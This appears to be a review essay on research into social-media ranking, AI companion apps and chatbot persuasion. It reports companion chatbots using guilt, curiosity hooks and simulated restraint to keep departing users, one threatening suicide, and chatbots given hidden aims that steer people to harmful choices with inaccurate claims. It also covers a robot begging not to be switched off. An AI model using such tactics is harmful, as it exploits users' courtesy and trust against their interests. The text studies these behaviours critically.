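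Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger than the recent ones (0.47 standard deviations) and made readers feel angrier (0.27 overall and 0.37 among political tweets). They also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, which fits a system that favours whatever provokes a reaction.

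Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. So for political posts, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted to see. Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap among 715 American users of X. Accounts that users followed tended to post in line with the users' stated values, while posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against those values. The researchers suspect that angry replies drive a feedback loop but have not yet tested this experimentally.

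When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed made readers happier and less angry, partly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side of politics. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a feed that is more pleasant but also more one-sided. All these ratings describe reactions to single tweets, so they explain how a feed provokes emotions but can't show how long the emotions last.

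### Small effects on a billion people

Kramer and colleagues admitted that their effects were small, "as small as d = 0.001", but argued that they still mattered on a platform as large as Facebook. In early 2013, they calculated, an effect of that size would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. (The 0.001 looks like a misprint, since the paper's test statistic implies about 0.01.)

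On its own, this calculation only restates a small effect. A larger platform has more altered words but also more unaltered ones, and its size doesn't make any individual worse off. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rain changes the emotional content of people's posts. Rain also falls on a billion people, so the same reasoning would make bad weather seem like an emergency. Multiplying by the number of users also multiplies any systematic error in using word counts to measure feeling.

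The argument is more convincing when a small shift moves some people across an important threshold. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve and the lowest 1% of people are in serious trouble. If leaving Facebook raised everyone's score by 0.060 standard deviations, about 0.85% would remain below that threshold, or 1.5 million fewer people in every billion. This assumes that the people at the bottom improve as much as everyone else, which can't be inferred from an average. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between people who started in a better or worse emotional state than the median, but that comparison reveals little about the lowest 1%. The calculation also applies an effect measured in paid American volunteers during an election season to the whole world.

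The total effect across users matters to a company that must choose one ranking for everybody. If two rankings cost the same and one makes people very slightly less angry, the company has a good reason to use it, even if no user would notice. But it would also have to add up the other ranking's benefits, including any small pleasures the calmer feed would remove.

A change to a whole platform could also have larger effects than the trials measured, because people influence one another. Coviello and colleagues estimated that for every person whose posts the rain changed directly, the posts of one or two friends elsewhere changed as well. Stray and colleagues expect the effects of ranking to spread in a similar way. If hostile posts stopped reaching large audiences, politicians and journalists might write fewer of them, and calmer readers might share fewer. Their trial couldn't test this because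 it changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while those who wrote the posts carried on as before.

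## Guilt, curiosity and politeness when a user tries to leave

According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), which covers research by De Freitas and colleagues, 11% to 20% of users said goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, the share rose above half after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply, and a company that earns more when people stay longer has a motive to use that reply to keep them there.

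### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps, using a GPT language model to play the user. In each conversation, the model and the app's chatbot exchanged four pairs of messages, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. The paper's summary describes these as "1,200 real farewells", although the goodbyes were scripted and only the apps' replies were real.

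On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a mental health app called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave the headline figure as 43%, which may be why the later version's closing discussion still says "nearly half".

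The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common tactic, found in 34% of these replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it ("Please don't leave, I need you!"). In 20%, it pressed the user for an answer ("Why? Are you going somewhere?"), and in 16% it offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie it had supposedly taken that day. In 13%, it acted out holding the user back, for instance by grabbing their arm. In 3%, it ignored the goodbye, as when a chatbot answers "goodnight" with another question about the user's day.

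These percentages are shares of goodbyes, and most conversations end without one. If users say goodbye in 11% to 20% of conversations, and 37% of replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 7% of conversations. Users who talk for longer would see them more often.

De Freitas and colleagues now call such farewells a relational dark pattern because they rely on the user's relationship with the product. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, list 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots, including prolonging conversations and simulating vulnerability. They take differences between platforms as a sign that design choices matter, even where no designer intended the behaviour.

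The gap between Flourish and PolyBuzz fits that view but doesn't prove that PolyBuzz planned its chatbots' replies. De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly selected popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling to the user because that is its role. They leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

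### The farewell experiment

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", an AI companion they had built on GPT-4. A message then told participants that the required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so it couldn't have been anyone's reason for staying.

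| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Effect size for messages (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell (control) | 0.23 | 16 | – |
| Plea of need ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |
| Suggestion that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
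| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, and the curiosity hook had by far the largest effect. The claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement "up to 14x" comes from the hook's effect on messages:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 = 14.7

The ratio is so large because the control figure is close to zero. It also depends on the measure, since the hook increased the number of words about sixfold and the time spent about fivefold. Although the hook had a large effect on what people did in the next two minutes, it kept the average person for only another 82 seconds, during which they typed a few messages of about five words each.

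The comparison also exaggerates how much of the effect was due to manipulation. The neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while several of the manipulative replies invited an answer. For example, someone told that Jessie has one more thing to say has to write back to find out what it is. A second control group, sent a friendly question such as "Doing anything nice this evening?", would have helped separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of simply being asked a question.

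### Which feelings kept people talking

Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing to chat. De Freitas and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a reply changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted how long people continued the conversation.

Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. After the plea of need, curiosity instead shortened the conversation, perhaps because the plea made people less interested in what the chatbot would write next.

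These results are less secure than the message counts. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's replies but couldn't assign feelings, so something else about the people who felt curious could explain why they stayed. Curiosity was also hard to separate from enjoyment. In a follow-up experiment, the two ratings correlated at 0.74, and curiosity's estimated effect on the number of words disappeared when the analysis included both.

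That follow-up gives better evidence that enjoyment wasn't the cause. People who got the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 in the control groups, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without the hook. Many people expected more chatting to be pleasant, but the hook raised only their curiosity.

### Manipulated emotion or good manners

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 continued chats, 50 for each tactic. Most people repeated that they were leaving, but 43% answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively (a conversation could fall into more than one category). After the curiosity hook, every participant was curious, typically asking what Jessie wanted to say. The restraint reply drew the most hostility, including "Are you threatening me?"

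Some participants were very considerate. When Jessie asked one of them "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant answered "You have been more than enough". Another offered to come back after 8 p.m. that day after Jessie pretended to grab their arm. Others felt no duty to be polite, and one replied "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

The polite answers seem to come more from manners than pity. Among people who wrote back, 54% were polite after the plea of need and 55% after the milder "You're leaving already?", whereas pity should have made people more polite after the plea. With about 50 conversations in each group, this comparison could miss a modest difference. The questionnaire also didn't cover embarrassment or a sense of obligation, so its results can't distinguish people who were uncomfortable about being rude from those who typed "You take care of yourself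 too" out of habit.

The experiment may have produced some of this behaviour. The researchers decided when participants would say goodbye and supplied the words, so a person who wrote "I really have to go" may simply have been finishing a paid task. In ordinary life, people also often say goodbye several times before they leave, as De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette.

A chatbot can still manipulate people through their good manners. A telephone salesman who never pauses can keep customers on the line without making them feel much, because they are reluctant to hang up on someone who is talking. The messages that followed Jessie's plea are therefore better evidence that a chatbot can exploit courtesy than that it can easily make a stranger feel guilty.

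Participants showed Jessie this courtesy even though the researchers had told them they would be talking to an AI. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, interviewed Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the list of 37 dark patterns, who believes that nearly all users realise they are talking to a chatbot. Luria therefore doubts that the regular reminders in many proposed US laws would change how people respond. The experiment supports that doubt, though it didn't test a reminder at the moment of leaving.

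### Longer conversations and the cost to companies

The follow-up experiment tested whether people need to get to know a chatbot before a farewell tactic works. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,160 people to talk to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes, then gave them the curiosity hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook worked about equally well after either length of conversation, which suggests that it needs very little rapport. The experiment didn't include a plea, so it didn't test whether guilt needs more. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, "No one should feel like they're immune to this," though the averages don't show that everyone is susceptible.

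In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user of a fictional app said goodbye and the chatbot replied. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the restraint reply. After those last two replies, people also said they would be much more likely to criticise the app to others. After the curiosity hook, the average was 43, which is not significantly different from the average after the neutral reply.

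So the tactic that kept people longest appeared to harm the company least. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In the experiment, however, readers rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company, so they may have noticed the trick and thought it harmless. According to a more recent summary of the research, people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to stay because they were curious, so noticing may offer some protection.

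These ratings are predictions by people who read two lines of dialogue, and users of a real app may behave differently. If the predictions are right, a company that judged its chatbot by how long people stayed after saying goodbye could reward pleas that later drive those people away. It would favour the curiosity hook even more strongly, and user complaints would do little to correct this.

### A robot that begged to stay on

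An older experiment found signs that a machine's plea can arouse pity. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta, while an experimenter in another room secretly chose its responses. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared the dark would not end.

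When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. The other 30 who heard the objection still tried to switch it off, but they hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds first, compared with 4.7 seconds for people with a silent robot.

Confusion, as well as pity, may explain why people hesitated to switch off a robot that objected. Half the participants had met a chatty robot that joked and talked about its birthday, and half a businesslike one that only recorded their answers. People liked the chatty robot more, but they weren't significantly more likely to leave it on. When the robot objected, they hesitated for 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty and 14.4 seconds if it had been businesslike. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden outburst from a machine that had shown no feelings confused people, who needed time to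 make sense of it.

The reasons people gave for leaving the robot on are better evidence of pity. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Others mentioned curiosity, a fear of doing something wrong or having been free to choose. People can misremember their reasons or make them sound better, and 14 is a small number, but most of these participants described the robot's fear or wishes as mattering.

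Pity may have mattered more with Nao than with Jessie because Nao had a body and named a harm that the participant was about to cause by pressing a button. Sparing Nao also took almost no effort, since participants had to wait in the room anyway, while staying with Jessie meant typing more messages. The experiments also measured feelings differently, so the contrast could partly reflect the questions. In both experiments, participants had known the machine for no more than 15 minutes.

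### Pleas in a long relationship

Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, some for more than a year. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which seems to describe the same group, reports that 12 of the thirteen filled in a diary and one handed over a full chat log. Some participants used companion apps and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

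Several users described the sort of obligation that was hard to find in the farewell experiment. One woman's companion asked her over and over, every morning, whether she really loved him. She kept swearing she did, and came to think he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only when they talked. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion told him it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked about its concerns.

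Another woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support. She recalled that the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". In the most extreme case, a woman tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person but was still frightened. That relationship ended, and she told the researchers she was scared to try another.

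Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to the product's benefit and the user's detriment. In one case, a woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and her efforts to win him back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. But the researchers only saw the chats and couldn't establish whether a company had planned any of this. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness.

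The 16 accounts can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached some people who had already posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which chats to share, and some of what they described had happened years earlier. The study also had no comparison group, so the woman who hesitated over deleting Replika might have hesitated even if it had simply said goodbye.

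Even so, the interviews point to a gap in the experiments. People usually feel guilty only if they believe they have wronged someone, and few would think they owed anything to a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier in a paid study. A user who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may feel that they do owe it something, and its plea might then be much more powerful than Jessie's. Repeated pleas might also lose their effect, or annoy the user so much that they leave for good. A single session can't distinguish between these possibilities or show whether the person comes back the next day.

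A better test would randomly vary how a companion app responds when established users say goodbye over several months, and track their guilt, the time they spend on the app and whether they keep using it. Researchers could ethically include a curiosity hook or a mild reproach, but not a suicide threat. Evidence about the most extreme pleas will probably have to come from interviews and chat logs.

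## Whether emotional appeals change decisions and beliefs

Appeals to guilt, fear or hope matter more if they change what a person chooses or believes than if they only prolong a chat by a minute. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot that had a hidden aim has changed many people's choices, but instructing the chatbot to use emotional and other manipulative tactics has usually added little to the effect.

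### Bad advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people sought a chatbot's advice on behalf of an imaginary user. Half asked about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest asked about emotional dilemmas: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work. For each of three scenarios, participants rated four options, one sensible and three harmful, on a ten-point scale before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. In the emotional dilemmas, the sensible option was to take practical steps and draw on other people's support. The harmful options were to withdraw, to vent without trying to solve the problem, and to blame oneself.

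The researchers built three chatbots on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model. They instructed a neutral one to act in the user's interest. They told a manipulative one that it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the sensible one. They gave the third the same aim and a list of eleven tactics from research on manipulation, including guilt trips, flattery and "pleasure induction", which means getting the user to imagine how good the harmful option will feel.

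In the emotional dilemmas, people made a harmful shift in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 41.5% with the one that also had the list of tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. A shift was harmful if a person's top-rated option changed from the sensible one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another, so the figures include some people who were already leaning towards a bad choice.

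The average ratings show a milder effect. People's rating of the sensible option fell only from 6.88 to 6.71 after a conversation with the manipulative chatbot, and from 7.39 to 7.11 when the chatbot had the list of tactics. With the neutral chatbot it rose from 7.22 to 8.25, so much of the gap between the groups came from good advice that the manipulated groups didn't get. The manipulative chatbots had a larger effect on ratings of the harmful option they promoted, which rose from 5.75 to 7.19 without the list and from 5.99 to 6.61 with it. On average, people who talked to the chatbot with the list still rated the sensible option higher than the harmful one.

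Harmful shifts were more common with purchases, at 61.4% and 59.6% for the two manipulative chatbots and 28.3% for the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% instead of 61.4%, and 35.8% instead of 28.3%, but its detailed tables agree with the lower figures.) Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust AI too much on questions that seem objective, but harmful shifts were also more common with purchases when people talked to the neutral chatbot. Compared with that chatbot, the manipulative ones added 31 to 33 percentage points for purchases and about 29 for emotional dilemmas. On the abstract's figures, the effect on purchases would be the smaller of the two. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence that people are much more susceptible about money than about their feelings.

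The list of tactics made no significant difference to the rate of harmful shifts, but this doesn't show that emotional appeals are ineffective. Both manipulative chatbots were told to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, so the one without the list could also exploit them. The third chatbot, which had the list, used mostly pleasant tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, 45.8% of its replies used pleasure induction and only 5.1% used a guilt trip, so the experiment provides little evidence about guilt trips.

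An emotional dilemma is also different from an emotional appeal. A chatbot can give calm, reasonable-sounding bad advice about a quarrel with a friend, or use excitement to sell a fitness tracker. Every choice was also hypothetical, so following the advice had no real effect on participants' money or friendships.

### Ordering a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested a newer model on far more people, and led them to believe that some of their choices would cost them part of their bonus. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. The researchers instructed Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and gave it only a hidden goal in others. The table below shows how many people switched to the side that the model or the control group's information cards favoured, among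 those who initially opposed it.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Model with only a hidden goal | Model with orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, people were much more likely to switch after talking to the model than after reading the cards, but the orders to manipulate made little further difference. Across four outcomes on each of three topics, the two versions of the model differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. In those three, the version ordered to manipulate got more people to switch supplements and more often strengthened an existing preference for a supplement or an investment.

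The supplement results may mean that manipulation works better on health questions. But people also rated the version with orders as more knowledgeable about supplements (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78) and more helpful (3.16 against 2.71), so it may have been better at holding a conversation for reasons unrelated to emotion. The version with only a goal also had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information, which may have limited what it could offer. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell which tactics, if any, changed people's minds about supplements.

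Effects on action were smaller. After talking to the model about a policy, 40% of people agreed to sign a petition for its side if the model had been told to manipulate them and 39% if it had been given only a goal, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. About 15% of each group that talked to the model offered to donate part of their bonus, compared with 12% of the card readers, but this difference was not statistically significant. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to commit to acting, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

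### Why fear and guilt went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which tactics appeared in the policy conversations that changed people's minds. They counted an appeal to fear only if the model exaggerated or invented a danger. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. People were more likely to change their beliefs if the model had attacked another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

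The findings do not show that frightening people makes them harder to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the model, but the model chose its tactics during the conversation. It may have used fear appeals when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the fear appeal and the lack of change.

Comparing people who were frightened with people who weren't could be misleading if the model uses fear only on those who are harder to persuade. Suppose an ordinary argument would change the minds of 60 out of 100 open-minded people, but only 20 out of 100 stubborn people, and that using fear would raise the second number to 30. If the model frightens all the stubborn people and none of the others, 30% of the frightened people change their minds, compared with 60% of the rest. Fear then appears to make people harder to persuade, even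 though it persuaded ten more of them.

The correlation could still arise because fear and guilt backfire. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the chatbot's pushier replies annoyed some people. But the correlation can't show whether they do, and it is equally weak evidence that attacking other groups works, since a model may start criticising opponents only after the user has shown some dislike of them. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for testing many tactics at once. The language model that identified the tactics was also unreliable on difficult cases, agreeing with human judges only 57% of the time.

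The randomised comparison is better evidence. Telling Gemini to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its policy replies that contained a manipulative tactic, but did not detectably change the results. This finding applies only to the mixture of tactics Gemini happened to use. If guilt persuaded some people and irritated others, or if fear backfired while another tactic worked, the effects could have cancelled out.

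### Facts in political conversations

Researchers need to assign tactics at random to find out which ones work. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports three experiments that did this with 76,977 adults in the UK. Nineteen language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies in each conversation. The simplest strategy was to be as persuasive as possible, and another was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others came from psychology, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), or drawing out the listener's experiences without judging them (deep canvassing).

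The simple instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The instruction to use facts moved them by 10.6 points, the most of the eight instructions. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the simple instruction. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that came fully trained from their developers, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

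Persuasion that relies on facts can still be dishonest. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under another instruction. When the researchers told a different model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and nobody can check 25 claims in that time. Some listeners may have weighed the evidence, while others may just have been impressed by how much of it there was. A chatbot that persuaded people through quantity alone would bypass their reason without stirring any emotion.

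The weak results for psychological strategies apply only to these models. The researchers point out that such strategies may work better for human persuaders, for example if people find AI less empathetic.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were the US minimum wage and college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, GPT-5 won over about 20 people in every 100 with a plain instruction to persuade, but only 11 with the instruction to use facts. GPT-4.1 dropped less in the first experiment, from 17 to 13. The instruction appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17 to 20) and Grok 4 (10 to 14), though these gains are small compared with the uncertainty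 in the estimates.

With the plain instruction, the models cited less evidence and appealed more to values such as fairness. GPT-5 also made unusually frequent calls to action, such as urging people to contact a politician. Across 4,790 conversations, calls to action were most strongly associated with a change of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had no clear association. Opinions also tended to change more when the model validated the user's concerns or feelings, and less when it openly argued with the user.

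Chen, Kalla and Le warn that these are only correlations, as with Gemini's appeals to fear. A model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has just agreed with it, and to argue with someone who hasn't. So their experiments give good evidence that emphasizing facts can make some models less persuasive, but much weaker evidence about which approaches are more persuasive.

### Emotional language and faulty arguments

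Some evidence suggests that emotional language interferes with reasoning. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 800 emotional versions of 200 short arguments that each contained a logical fallacy. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them. One emotional version also invited readers to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. Three people judged each argument, picking one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was.

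People spotted a fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional rewrites. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the rewrites. Their F1 score, which combines how many examples of each fallacy people catch with how often their labels are correct, fell 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48. Emotion may not explain all of this drop. When the researchers checked a sample of rewrites from a wider set of models and writing techniques, 11% no longer had the same faulty reasoning as the originals.

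People found the flaws in the emotional arguments harder to identify, but they rated those arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. The average rating was just 1.67 out of 5, so there was plenty of room for a larger increase. Readers can evidently remain unconvinced by an argument even when they can't identify its flaw. Personal stories and emotionally loaded words impaired fallacy detection by similar amounts, but the stories made arguments slightly more convincing and the loaded words made them slightly less convincing.

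Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment found the arguments more convincing than readers who felt nothing. Those who felt fear or sadness were the worst at identifying fallacies, while those who felt enjoyment were the best. The researchers suggest that fear and sadness may persuade by impairing scrutiny, while enjoyment may make people more open to an argument without making them less critical. This is only a possibility because the feelings weren't randomly assigned, and someone who already finds a warning plausible is more likely to be frightened by it. The models often failed to produce the intended feeling, and readers reported no emotion in about half of their judgements.

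Outside an experiment, people don't usually read with a list of fallacies beside them, and emotional language might hide more flaws from readers who aren't looking for them. But Chen, Greschner and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or removing emotion made no difference to how convincing an argument was in more than half of cases. Where it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

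*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared how persuasive models and people were. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The two were therefore about equally persuasive on average, though both could still have had an effect. If emotion were the key to persuasion, people might be expected to do better than models.

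Hölbling and colleagues observe that the human messages were typically more vivid and personal, while the models' messages relied more on analysis and information. The two were equally persuasive on average, which could mean that emotional vividness matters little, or that it matters a good deal and the models made up for it with better arguments. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations, because the messages also differed in many other ways. Results varied widely between studies, and some studies measured how effective people thought a message was instead of whether it changed their views.

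The researchers finished their search in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, so the average is an outdated measure of what AI can do. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, newer models won over about 20 in every 100 people on immigration, compared with 13 or 14 for a campaign video. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the models had a whole conversation to answer objections.

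### Stirring a feeling and gaining trust

Feelings could influence beliefs in two ways, and these experiments mostly test only one. A chatbot can stir a feeling that sways a particular judgement, for example by frightening someone about a policy before asking their opinion of it. It can also gain a person's trust, so that they accept its later claims more easily, even when those claims aren't emotional.

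A woman who has talked to a companion app every evening through her mother's illness might ask it whether a supplement is worth buying. If the app recommends the supplement and describes five studies, she may not look them up because she is fond of the app and believes it cares about her. A researcher who checked the app's reply for fear, guilt or flattery would not find any.

This possibility makes the success of factual persuasion less reassuring. A person who hears 25 claims in nine minutes has to take most of them on trust, so a chatbot that persuades with information depends heavily on that trust. Affection could increase it even if the chatbot's direct emotional appeals have little effect.

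People in these experiments often thought well of chatbots that were working against them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 76% and 87% of participants who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful. In the emotional dilemmas, fewer than 10% mentioned any sign of a hidden motive, although nobody asked them directly about one. In the policy conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, people rated Gemini as equally helpful whether or not it was told to manipulate them, and only slightly less balanced when it was. These ratings don't show that trust changed anyone's mind, because people may also come to think well of a chatbot after it has convinced them.

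To measure the effect of trust, researchers would have to let people get to know a warm or a reserved chatbot, then have both make the same claims in the same words. None of these experiments did that, and most participants had only one conversation. The closest they came to a test was the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, where each person talked to the same chatbot about three problems over roughly an hour. In the emotional dilemmas, harmful shifts became somewhat more common in later conversations, as they would if people were coming to trust the chatbot. But the trend wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), tiredness could also explain it, and it didn't appear for purchases.

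## Attachment to chatbots

Researchers can provoke guilt or curiosity in a single session, but a lasting bond with a particular partner takes longer to form. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had people talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month to test whether a warmer chatbot produces a stronger bond. Other evidence comes from people whose chatbot changed or disappeared when the company updated its software.

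### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in warmth and as little else as possible. They controlled warmth with a steering vector because a user can undo written instructions to be friendly or formal by asking the chatbot to act differently. When they simulated such requests, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while those controlled with a steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

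A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes how a language model behaves. The model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before producing each word. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one detached, the researchers trained a vector that makes warm replies more likely when they add it at one of the middle layers, and detached replies more likely when they subtract it:

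h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers the model would normally have at that layer, v is the vector, and λ sets its strength. The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) joked, professed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and expressed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbots as warmer with each increase in λ, but almost equally coherent. The vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5 (the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ). Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from sycophancy.

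In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with a certain level of warmth, with or without a memory of earlier conversations, and a type of topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about UK policy). In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same chatbots, also assigned at random, and answered more questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to a trial, and those who volunteer for a month of daily chats may differ from those who volunteer for one session. Differences between one conversation and twenty are therefore weaker evidence than differences between warm and cold chatbots.

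The table compares the two warm strengths with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All the ratings are out of 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging (average over the month) | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable (average over the month) | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful (average over the month) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
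| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable confiding in the AI | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones more. A developer who surveyed people after one conversation would therefore have overestimated their preference for warmth a month later.

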